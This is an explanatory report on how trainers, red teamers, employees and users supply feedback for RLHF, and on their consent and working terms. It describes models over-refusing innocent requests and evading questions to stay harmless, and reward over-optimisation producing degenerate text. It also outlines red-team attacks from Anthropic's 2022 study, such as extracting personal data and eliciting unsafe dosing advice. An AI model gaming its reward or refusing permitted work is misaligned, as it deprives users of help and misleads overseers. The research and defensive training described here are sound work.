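# Human feedback from trainers, red teamers and users in AI training, and consent to the use of user data

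## What counts as human feedback, and how does it change a model?

In AI training, human feedback is any example, judgement or correction from a person that a developer uses to change how a model behaves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, gather it from people they pay and from people who use their chatbots. Giving feedback is ordinary work for paid staff, but the arrangement with users is less ordinary because the person who rates an answer has usually also written the question, which may contain a recipe, a contract or a medical history.

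### From predicting text to answering questions

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one, in a vast quantity of text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each guess, and after enough text the likely continuations are "right", "around" or "back".

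A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pre-trained, produced "George W. Bush" and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but the further training taught Tülu to treat the text as a question and answer it.

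All of this later work is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it shifts towards answers that people judge better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Developers use human feedback mainly in the first two, where no program can determine what a good answer is.

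### Who gives the feedback

In an August privacy sheet, OpenAI (2025) lists four groups whose feedback goes into its models: AI trainers, red teamers, employees, and users "whose data control settings allow model improvements". A data control is an account setting that determines whether the company may train on a user's content. OpenAI had published the same list more than a year earlier in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024).

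An AI trainer, usually a contractor, might write a clear explanation of photosynthesis for a ten-year-old, which the model is then trained to imitate. A red teamer tries to make the model fail. OpenAI mentions tests for privacy risks, so a red teamer might get the model to give out a private person's telephone number and report the prompt that worked, and developers could then train the model to refuse it. OpenAI's list gives no detail on employees, but a likely example is an engineer who uses an unreleased version and reports that it invents file names. A user might choose between two answers to the same question, as ChatGPT once prompted Lambert to do. Lambert reprints the two answers, which were very similar in content, to show how noisy such choices can be.

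These categories are loose. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, workers from data platforms select preferred responses, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, so one workforce does the jobs of both trainer and red teamer. OpenAI's newer help page mentions only users, human trainers and researchers.

### The forms it takes

The form of feedback that takes the most work is a written answer, which shows the model what to do. A comparison takes less work because the person only picks the better of two answers. According to Lambert, developers rely on comparisons mainly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The usual questionnaire has a five-point scale running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which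 rules out ties, but the researchers then reduced each response to A or B for training. The preferred answer isn't always correct, since both answers may be wrong and the choice then shows only which was less wrong.

A rating scores a single answer, either from one to five or with a thumbs up or down. A correction carries more information, since a user who writes "the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney" has both identified the error and given the right answer. The least direct feedback is a behavioural trace, such as the user asking for a new answer, repeating the question or closing the tab.

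Ratings, comments and corrections are explicit feedback, because the user gives them on purpose. A trace is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that somebody else interprets as a rating. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, receives a list, and sends the same request again with the word "Best" added. The paper interprets the repetition as dissatisfaction, although the user didn't complain. That interpretation is plausible, but a person might also repeat a request because they liked the first list and wanted more.

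Researchers define explicit and implicit feedback differently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts any feedback in a user's next message as implicit, including "Great job!" and a statement that the answer was wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels "good job" as explicit positive feedback and labels requests for a new answer separately. A figure for how much implicit feedback a chatbot receives therefore means little without the definition used. For questions of consent, it is more useful to consider whether the person intended to give feedback. People who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button know they are sending the company a judgement, but they may not realise that rephrasing a question can do the same.

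### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The best-known method for using human judgements to change a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert reports the size of each stage.

1. Developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on about 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, mostly written by people. The model now answers questions, with uneven quality.
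2. The model produces several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, its estimate of how well people would like the answer.
3. The main model practises on about 31,000 prompts. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the main model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

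The second step needs a way to get from choices to numbers. Developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 69 per cent. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. If the person preferred A, the loss is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. If they preferred B, which had a predicted chance of only 31 per cent, the loss is about 1.17. Training lowers the average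 loss over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

The predicted percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69 per cent, so a score of 1.2 doesn't show how good an answer is on its own. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, add that the whole scale can shift from one request to the next without affecting the comparisons. The formula also assumes that each answer has the same underlying strength for everybody. If 69 people in a hundred prefer A and 31 prefer B, a gap of 0.8 fits the data perfectly, but the result doesn't show who the 31 were or why they disagreed.

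In the third step it might seem enough to push the scores as high as possible. But a reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a model trained hard against it can find answers that score well and that no person would want. Lambert's examples of such runs include repeated text, sudden changes of language and nonsense. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

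Here x is the request, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another; it is zero when both models give each answer the same probability. The number β sets how heavily moving away is penalized. The penalty keeps training from raising the reward by moving the model far from the fluent text it already produced.

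Chi and colleagues give an exact solution that shows how much β matters. The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the frozen copy gives answers A and B equally often, and their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4, then with β at 1 the trained model gives A about 2.2 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the ratio is nearly 3,000 to one, so a modest preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the product. The penalty slows this but cannot fix a reward model that scores the wrong things, and Lambert regards some degree of over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF.

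Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the same exact solution to train the main model directly on the comparisons. People would give feedback in the same way with either method.

### Three uses of one conversation

"Training on conversations" can mean several things. Suppose a user, recently dismissed after an illness, names their former employer and asks a chatbot for a cover letter. The user gives the chatbot's draft a thumbs-down and types a better opening paragraph.

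A developer can use the request as a practice prompt. The model then writes new letters and the reward model scores them, without using the chatbot's original letter or the user's thumbs-down. The developer can also train the model to imitate the letter, perhaps with the user's new opening, so that it learns to produce those words in reply to such a request. Or the developer can use the thumbs-down, together with the request and the letter, to help train a reward model, which scores answers but does not write them.

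These uses expose the user in different ways. When developers train a model to imitate answers, they commonly mask the user's messages, as Lambert explains. The model reads the messages as context, but the loss covers only the reply, so training does not directly teach the model to predict what the user typed. Pre-training has no such mask and teaches the model to predict every token. Masking protects the user only partly, because a reply often repeats what the user disclosed. A cover letter, for example, would very likely name the user's old employer. Collecting "only ratings" still requires the text, because a reward model scores an answer in light of the request and would learn nothing from a rating without the conversation. OpenAI's help page explains only that different types of information may serve different purposes at different stages, so users cannot tell which of these uses a given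 chat will have.

### Judgements from other models

AI systems now do part of the judging. In Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices then train the reward model in place of human ones. AI judgements are attractive because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

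AI-generated labels are useful only so far as they match what people would have chosen. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the AI judge as a proxy for a human one and warns that the judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the main model learns, so many systems keep some human supervision. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI data. Noise tends to average out as data accumulate, but consistent bias does not. Lambert says AI-written text has largely replaced human writing as material for models to imitate, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers also still want people to supply the prompts that models practise on, so AI judges reduce the need for users' ratings more than the need for their prompts.

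### The vocabulary of consent

Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable person. Some of OpenAI's training data may include personal information, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Under opt-in, a company uses a person's data only after they agree, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* applies this rule to business customers. Under opt-out, the company may use the data until the person refuses, as with conversations in ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Retention is how long a company keeps a conversation, whether or not it trains on it, so refusing training does not by itself delete the conversation.

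## How do paid trainers and red teamers produce feedback, and on what terms?

Trainers and red teamers sign contracts and are paid for their feedback, so their consent looks simpler than that of a chatbot's users. But many of them don't know whose model they are training, and some have to accept monitoring of their computers to get the job. Their choices also affect how a model answers everyone else, so it matters who they are and what instructions they follow.

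### A labelling task, from instructions to quality check

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the source of the standard RLHF recipe, and described the trainers' work in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers by quality and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a grade of six out of seven for the written answers. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic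 group.

A labeller who passed read a customer's request and tried to work out what the customer wanted, skipping the request if its purpose was very unclear. The labeller scored each of the model's answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction. The labeller then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers is much quicker than judging 36 pairs separately.

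OpenAI's written instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, aims that sometimes conflict. While producing training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, so the same people graded the finished model by a different standard from the one used to train it. OpenAI also told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved.

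To control quality, the researchers trained new labellers, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and measured how often labellers agreed. For most comparisons they collected only one contractor's judgement, because a second would have cost more.

### Where the prompts came from

Labellers wrote many of the first prompts for training InstructGPT because OpenAI's customers rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3 models. Customers began sending them once an early version of InstructGPT was available, and the training sets reflect this change.

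| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Practice prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The first total is somewhat higher than Lambert's rounded figure of 10,000. Customers supplied 11 per cent of the prompts in the first set, 80 per cent in the second and all of them in the third. Contractors supplied nearly all the judgements, but even in this early project paid labour didn't replace user data, since most of the prompts came from customers.

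The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Whenever they used an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI notified them that it could train further models on their data. OpenAI left out data from customers who had built its models into working products. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user account, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the data. The average customer in the reward model's training set contributed about five prompts. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates that opened with the same long passage and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts.

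These were real precautions, but the notice informed people without asking for their consent. It also reached only the person typing. If a customer pasted in a colleague's email, the colleague would not have seen the notice and was protected only by the filter. The filter was built to find identifying details, but an email can contain other private information.

### How often labellers agreed, and whom they represented

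The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, and kept its judgements out of training. Members of that group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's researchers on an earlier project about summaries, so the contractors disagreed because people differ about which of two answers is better, not because they were careless.

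If two labellers agree 73 per cent of the time, a rough calculation suggests that a single labeller gives the minority's verdict about one time in six. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that every pair of answers divides labellers in the same proportion, with a share p preferring one answer. Two labellers picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73 per cent when p is about 0.84. In reality, labellers will be nearly unanimous on some pairs and almost evenly split on others. With only one judgement per comparison, nobody can tell from the training data which verdicts are the minority's.

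The reward model predicted the labellers' preferences fairly well. In one test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the quirks of particular contractors, but much weaker evidence about the public, because the unseen labellers had come through the same hiring process.

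Of the nineteen labellers who answered a demographic survey, three quarters were under 35, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Ouyang and colleagues describe the team as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English. They acknowledge that the labellers weren't the only influence. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases, and the customers decided what the questions were about. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups were the right people to ask, and they suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when an answer particularly affects them. That would have been hard to arrange because only one contractor labelled each comparison.

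### From general labellers to specialists

By late 2025, the people doing this work had come to include bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit such professionals to improve AI companies' models. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 article in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 also published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, and Scale AI claimed to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Other recruiters were looking for chefs, archivists, private detectives and wildlife scientists.

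According to Dzieza, the change came because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code automatically. Nobody has such a test for financial analysis, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of criteria that serve as the test. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing a bar exam.

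Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a request to summarise a lease. An answer earns four points for the correct date on which the tenant may leave, three for stating that the tenant pays for structural repairs and two for plain language, and loses five if it invents a clause. A summary in plain language that has the right date but omits the repairs scores six out of nine. A developer can use that score as a reward, much as a passed test rewards working code, and can reuse the rubric on every later attempt the model makes at the task. The developer may therefore apply one lawyer's idea of a good summary, including anything the lawyer forgot, thousands of times, whereas a comparison between two answers records a single choice.

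Some workers grade other people's rubrics, and some use a rubric to judge chatbot answers. Others write the ideal answer, known as a golden output, or set out the reasoning behind it step by step so that a model can learn from the steps too. Clients sometimes want only tasks that their model still fails, so Mercor also pays for these, which are called "stumpers". One retail specialist, who was trying to stump a model by asking for inventory dashboards, told Dzieza that it sounds easy but is really hard.

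The most elaborate projects prepare models to work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using ordinary office software. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own email addresses, calendars and chat application and acts as a real office, producing a hundred or more documents about, for example, a mining company that may go into the data-centre business. A second team then writes tasks set in this invented company, choosing ones the model fails, and adds golden outputs and rubrics. One person remembered working 16-hour days on the documents. The workers didn't know how many others were involved, but according to its name, one team was working on management-consulting world number 133.

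### Pay, pace and the quality of the data

The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what most contractors earn. In October 2026 recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Someone paid $400 an hour would earn that in twenty minutes. Most contractors must therefore either earn far less per hour or get very few hours, and workers' accounts suggest that both happen.

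Rates for similar work also vary widely between firms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from other firms' advertisements, shows that median rates in law, medicine and finance for roles open to US residents ran from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI on 4 December 2026. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst. These are offers, and the jobs may differ in difficulty, but a lawyer who knows only one platform could easily accept far less than the going rate.

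Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed from Mercor said that projects became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay fell. Katya, a former journalist identified by a pseudonym, started her first project only for it to disappear within days. A later project was nearly identical, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Work arrived without warning, and hundreds of people rushed to claim it before it ran out. Some contractors enjoyed the tasks and the money, at least at first. Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent. Both accounts can be true because rates vary so much among contractors.

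The pressure affects the data as well as the workers. Mercor's contractors install Insightful, a program that records their computer activity, and they can lose pay for time it counts as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, began switching it off while he read instructions and finished tasks unpaid, because he feared that slower workers would lose their places. A retail specialist, whose time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, switched it off so that she could ask two chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer and have another chatbot make the result sound human. In the article that 凤凰网 translated, the companies defend the monitoring as necessary to record hours accurately and to catch this kind of cheating, since they sell human expertise. They have a fair point, but the specialist cheated after her time limit had been cut by more than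 half, and the software evidently didn't prevent it.

### How red teamers attack a model

Labellers usually start from a real customer request, while red teamers invent requests to try to get a bad answer. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for Anthropic, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, who made 38,961 attacks in total. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork contractors received $20 an hour.

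Each worker wrote a short description of the plan and then talked to an AI assistant, usually for up to four turns. At every turn, the assistant offered two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. Afterwards, the worker rated the whole attempt from 0 (failure) to 4 (great success). The researchers let each worker decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the idea too subjective to define in advance.

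Workers counted about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful, and other people often disagreed. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated them on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the worker raised the second figure to 0.55. If raters call 35 per cent of attacks successful, two of them will agree by chance 54.5 per cent of the time, so a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77 per cent. By that measure, the red team's reviewers were about as consistent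 as InstructGPT's labellers, but their ratings are still a weak basis for a precise claim about how often a model misbehaves.

As with the labellers, a few people had a large influence, with about 50 of the workers carrying out some 80 per cent of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 82 per cent were white and none was under 25. Payment by the set also rewarded speed, and some workers reused a single template with different words swapped in. Others asked for dangerous technical instructions, though as far as the researchers knew, they lacked the expertise to tell whether the answers would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

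Current practice has moved in that direction. OpenAI says that internal and external experts in many fields test its models and that it uses their findings to improve them. Its privacy sheet doesn't give the number of testers or report how much they agree. According to its 2026 system card, Anthropic still has workers from data platforms do adversarial testing alongside their other tasks. The stumpers that Mercor buys are similar to red teaming, except that they are meant to find things a model can't do rather than things it shouldn't do.

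Ganguli and colleagues predicted that outsiders would struggle to learn how companies red team. Most organisations have good reason to keep their results private, since the transcripts are offensive and may be embarrassing, and somebody could use them to train a more harmful model. The team published its own attacks anyway because it judged that this would help other researchers more than wrongdoers. It made the decision largely alone and regretted the lack of shared rules for deciding whether to publish.

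### From a failure to training data

A transcript of a model behaving badly doesn't improve the model until someone turns it into a training example. Suppose a red teamer gets a chatbot to recommend doubling the dose of a prescribed medicine. A trainer could write a better reply that warns against changing the dose and suggests calling a pharmacist. As with a user's conversation, the developer can then use the better reply as an answer to imitate, pair it with the bad reply as a comparison for the reward model, or use the red teamer's message as a practice prompt.

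A fourth use is to train a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories. The developer labels the exchange "unsafe medical advice" and trains the classifier on it along with thousands of other labelled exchanges. The classifier can then block similar answers before they reach a user, without any change to the chatbot. Developers should keep some failures out of training and use them as tests, because a model trained on a question may pass it without having become safer in general.

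Ganguli and colleagues show how this worked at Anthropic. Red teamers attacked a version of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, protected only by a set of sample conversations showing good behaviour. The researchers used comparisons from these attacks to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which they then used in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant wrote 16 answers to each message and the red teamer saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. In RLHF, the researchers used the scores to train the assistant directly. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased, but unprotected models showed no such trend. Models protected by either method still produced harmful answers in some conversations.

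Some of the gain came from evasion, since the rejection-sampling models often stayed harmless by avoiding the question. The preference model therefore also learned from separate comparisons about helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues similarly worried that a model trained to refuse certain requests might also refuse innocent ones that resemble them. In the medicine example, the developer would want to add a question that the chatbot should answer, such as what to do after a missed dose.

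Red-team data can also contain personal information. In 916 of the attacks, workers tried to extract details about identifiable people. Some of the addresses the assistant produced seem to have been invented, but the researchers couldn't easily check details such as social security numbers, so they filtered out anything doubtful before publishing the data.

### Employees as a source of data

Employees usually give feedback as part of other work. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labellers against a standard its own researchers supplied, and Anthropic's staff found a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data while informally testing their own models. In 2026 Meta began recording what its employees did on their computers. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* reported in April that the tool, the Model Capability Initiative,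 would collect mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from staff in the United States. The recordings would serve as demonstrations of how people use a computer, for future agents to learn from, and employees would not have to judge a model's answers.

Meta told LeadDev that it tracked employees' clicks and keystrokes because its models needed real examples of people clicking buttons and moving through menus (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). At first employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some thought it would help build their replacements. Meta had promised not to use the data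 for anything except training AI. By early June staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026).

Meta had paused the whole programme by 23 June, when *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that sensitive data had been left exposed. A Meta engineer had found that people across the company could open the collected material, which included private conversations. The promise about how the data would be used had not kept it secure. The programme was still suspended two months later. Meta told reporters that it had not cancelled it permanently and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. According to Business Standard, Meta has not explained whether it trained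 any model on the recordings, so employees can't tell whether the pause came before their data was used.

### What the workers agree to

Contractors have at least applied for the job, but secrecy limits what they can know about it. In the interviews that 凤凰网 translated, managers refer to projects by code names and to the AI company only as "the client". Workers who discover the company's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. AI companies have a commercial reason for the secrecy, since rubrics and task designs would show a rival what they are trying to teach. But workers who object to a particular company or use of AI have no reliable way to turn down that work. Most of the people Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared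 retaliation.

Needing money also makes the terms hard to refuse. Katya accepted a background check and monitoring software after she had lost her content-marketing job to automation and needed a deposit for a flat. An Emmy-winning documentary maker described the work as being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. These people knew what they were agreeing to, and some were grateful for the income, but it's hard to treat their signatures as approval of every term.

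Distressing material is another risk, and the best-documented precautions against it come from the 2022 red-teaming project. Anthropic warned workers about offensive content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, saw a preview first and could skip any conversation. They also had a group chat with the research staff and an optional wellbeing survey after every ten tasks. Both red teamers and reviewers reported mostly positive feelings, and InstructGPT's labellers said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. These results call for some caution because the employers ran the surveys, only 19 labellers answered OpenAI's, and people who found the work upsetting could have left before anyone asked them.

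Some projects need data from the workers' own lives. One aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for an exercise plan while rattling pots and pans. Mercor interviews applicants on camera with an AI interviewer. Faces and voices can identify people, who can't easily change them after a leak as they could a password. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, reported for The Wall Street Journal on lawsuits alleging that Mercor trained AI models on recorded interviews and gave clients data it collected by monitoring contractors' computers. Mercor replied that it strongly disputes these "speculative claims" and will present the facts in court.

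OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI have asked contractors for real office documents as well as invented ones. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, an Outlook Business article citing Wired, reports that contractors were to upload work from past or current jobs together with the original request. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal details first and supplied a tool called Superstar Scrubbing to help. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a considerable intellectual property risk, because the scheme depends on each contractor to recognise what is confidential. A consultant, for example, may not know which figures in an old presentation a client regards as secret. Like the colleague whose email a customer pasted into the Playground, the employer and the client have not agreed to this use of their information.

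These firms also hold data about their workers, some of which hackers may have stolen from Mercor in March 2026. The hackers got in by tampering with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing the company, reports that they took several terabytes of data, possibly including highly sensitive information about candidates and contractors. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people and notes that the breach also exposed AI companies' training methods. By late April, Bindley had counted at least seven class actions.

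Mercor's clients responded to the breach in different ways. Meta suspended its work with the firm while it investigated. According to Benzinga's summary of a Wired report, OpenAI kept its projects running and said the breach had not affected its users' data, though it was still reviewing its own proprietary datasets. Anthropic declined to comment.

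## How do users' reactions become a training signal?

Users of a chatbot also judge its answers, but without a contract, instructions or pay. They can rate an answer in a second by pressing a heart, and those who never rate anything still leave a record of whether they replied, asked again or kept the code a model wrote. Meta and the code editor company Cursor have described in detail how they train on such reactions. Both found that the signal can change a model quickly and had to stop their models from getting good reactions through unwanted behavior.

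### Why the signal is attractive, and why it is hard to use

One attraction of user reactions is their scale. About 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used 100,000 heart reactions that people had left while talking to the Meta AI chatbot.

Users also reveal problems that a developer's staff may never think to test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some users wrote in Hindi and got answers in English. The team built training examples from these failures and collected extra comparisons to correct a reward model that favoured English. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

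Han and colleagues also argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on the annotators' choices learns what the researchers thought users should want, while reactions come from the users themselves. That is a fair criticism of paid feedback, but the people who press hearts aren't a representative sample either. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat on a warm note. Someone who gets a correct tax calculation and closes the app without reacting provides no training signal.

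Reactions are also rare. About one Meta AI message in a thousand receives a heart, so 100,000 hearts correspond to roughly 100 million messages. A heart shows approval of a single answer, whereas an annotator compares two answers to the same request. A user who hearts the last message of a long chat may have liked that message, an earlier one or just the subject.

Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison matters. From a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, they randomly removed one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but annotators had deliberately judged every answer in that dataset, so the experiment couldn't reproduce real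 traffic, where 999 messages in a thousand get no heart, for unknown reasons.

Some users are hostile, or want something the model shouldn't provide. A person who asks for help with a crime is unlikely to heart a refusal, so training on hearts teaches a model that refusing is bad. The Meta team tried filtering out such cases with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the cases in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

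### Teaching a model to predict hearts

Before training on hearts, the researchers checked whether hearts were related to lasting satisfaction, measured by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how much each person used the chatbot on that first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations don't show that earning a heart makes anyone stay, since people who already like a chatbot will probably both react warmly and come back.

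The researchers then built a dataset of a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label, which was 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. If they had sampled traffic evenly, only about a thousand examples would have had hearts, so they raised the share to 10 per cent. They trained a small Llama model on the data to estimate the probability of a heart, and called the result P[Love]. The loss for each example is −ln(p) if the reply got a heart and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is the model's estimate. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula used for comparisons, this loss needs only one reply at a time.

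Raising the share of hearts changes what the scores mean. Suppose P[Love] is well calibrated on its training data and gives a reply a score of 0.5. Among training examples with that score, there is one without a heart for every one with a heart. But the training data has 9 unhearted messages for each heart, while real traffic has 999, so each unhearted example stands for 111 real ones. In real traffic there would be 111 unhearted replies for each hearted one, and the chance of a heart is

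1 / (1 + 111) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

That is about nine times the average, but more than 99% of such replies would still get no heart. The calculation assumes that Meta picked the unhearted examples at random. The difference between the score and the actual chance of a heart doesn't affect the ranking of replies, which is what matters for training, but anyone who read 0.5 as an even chance would overestimate it more than fiftyfold.

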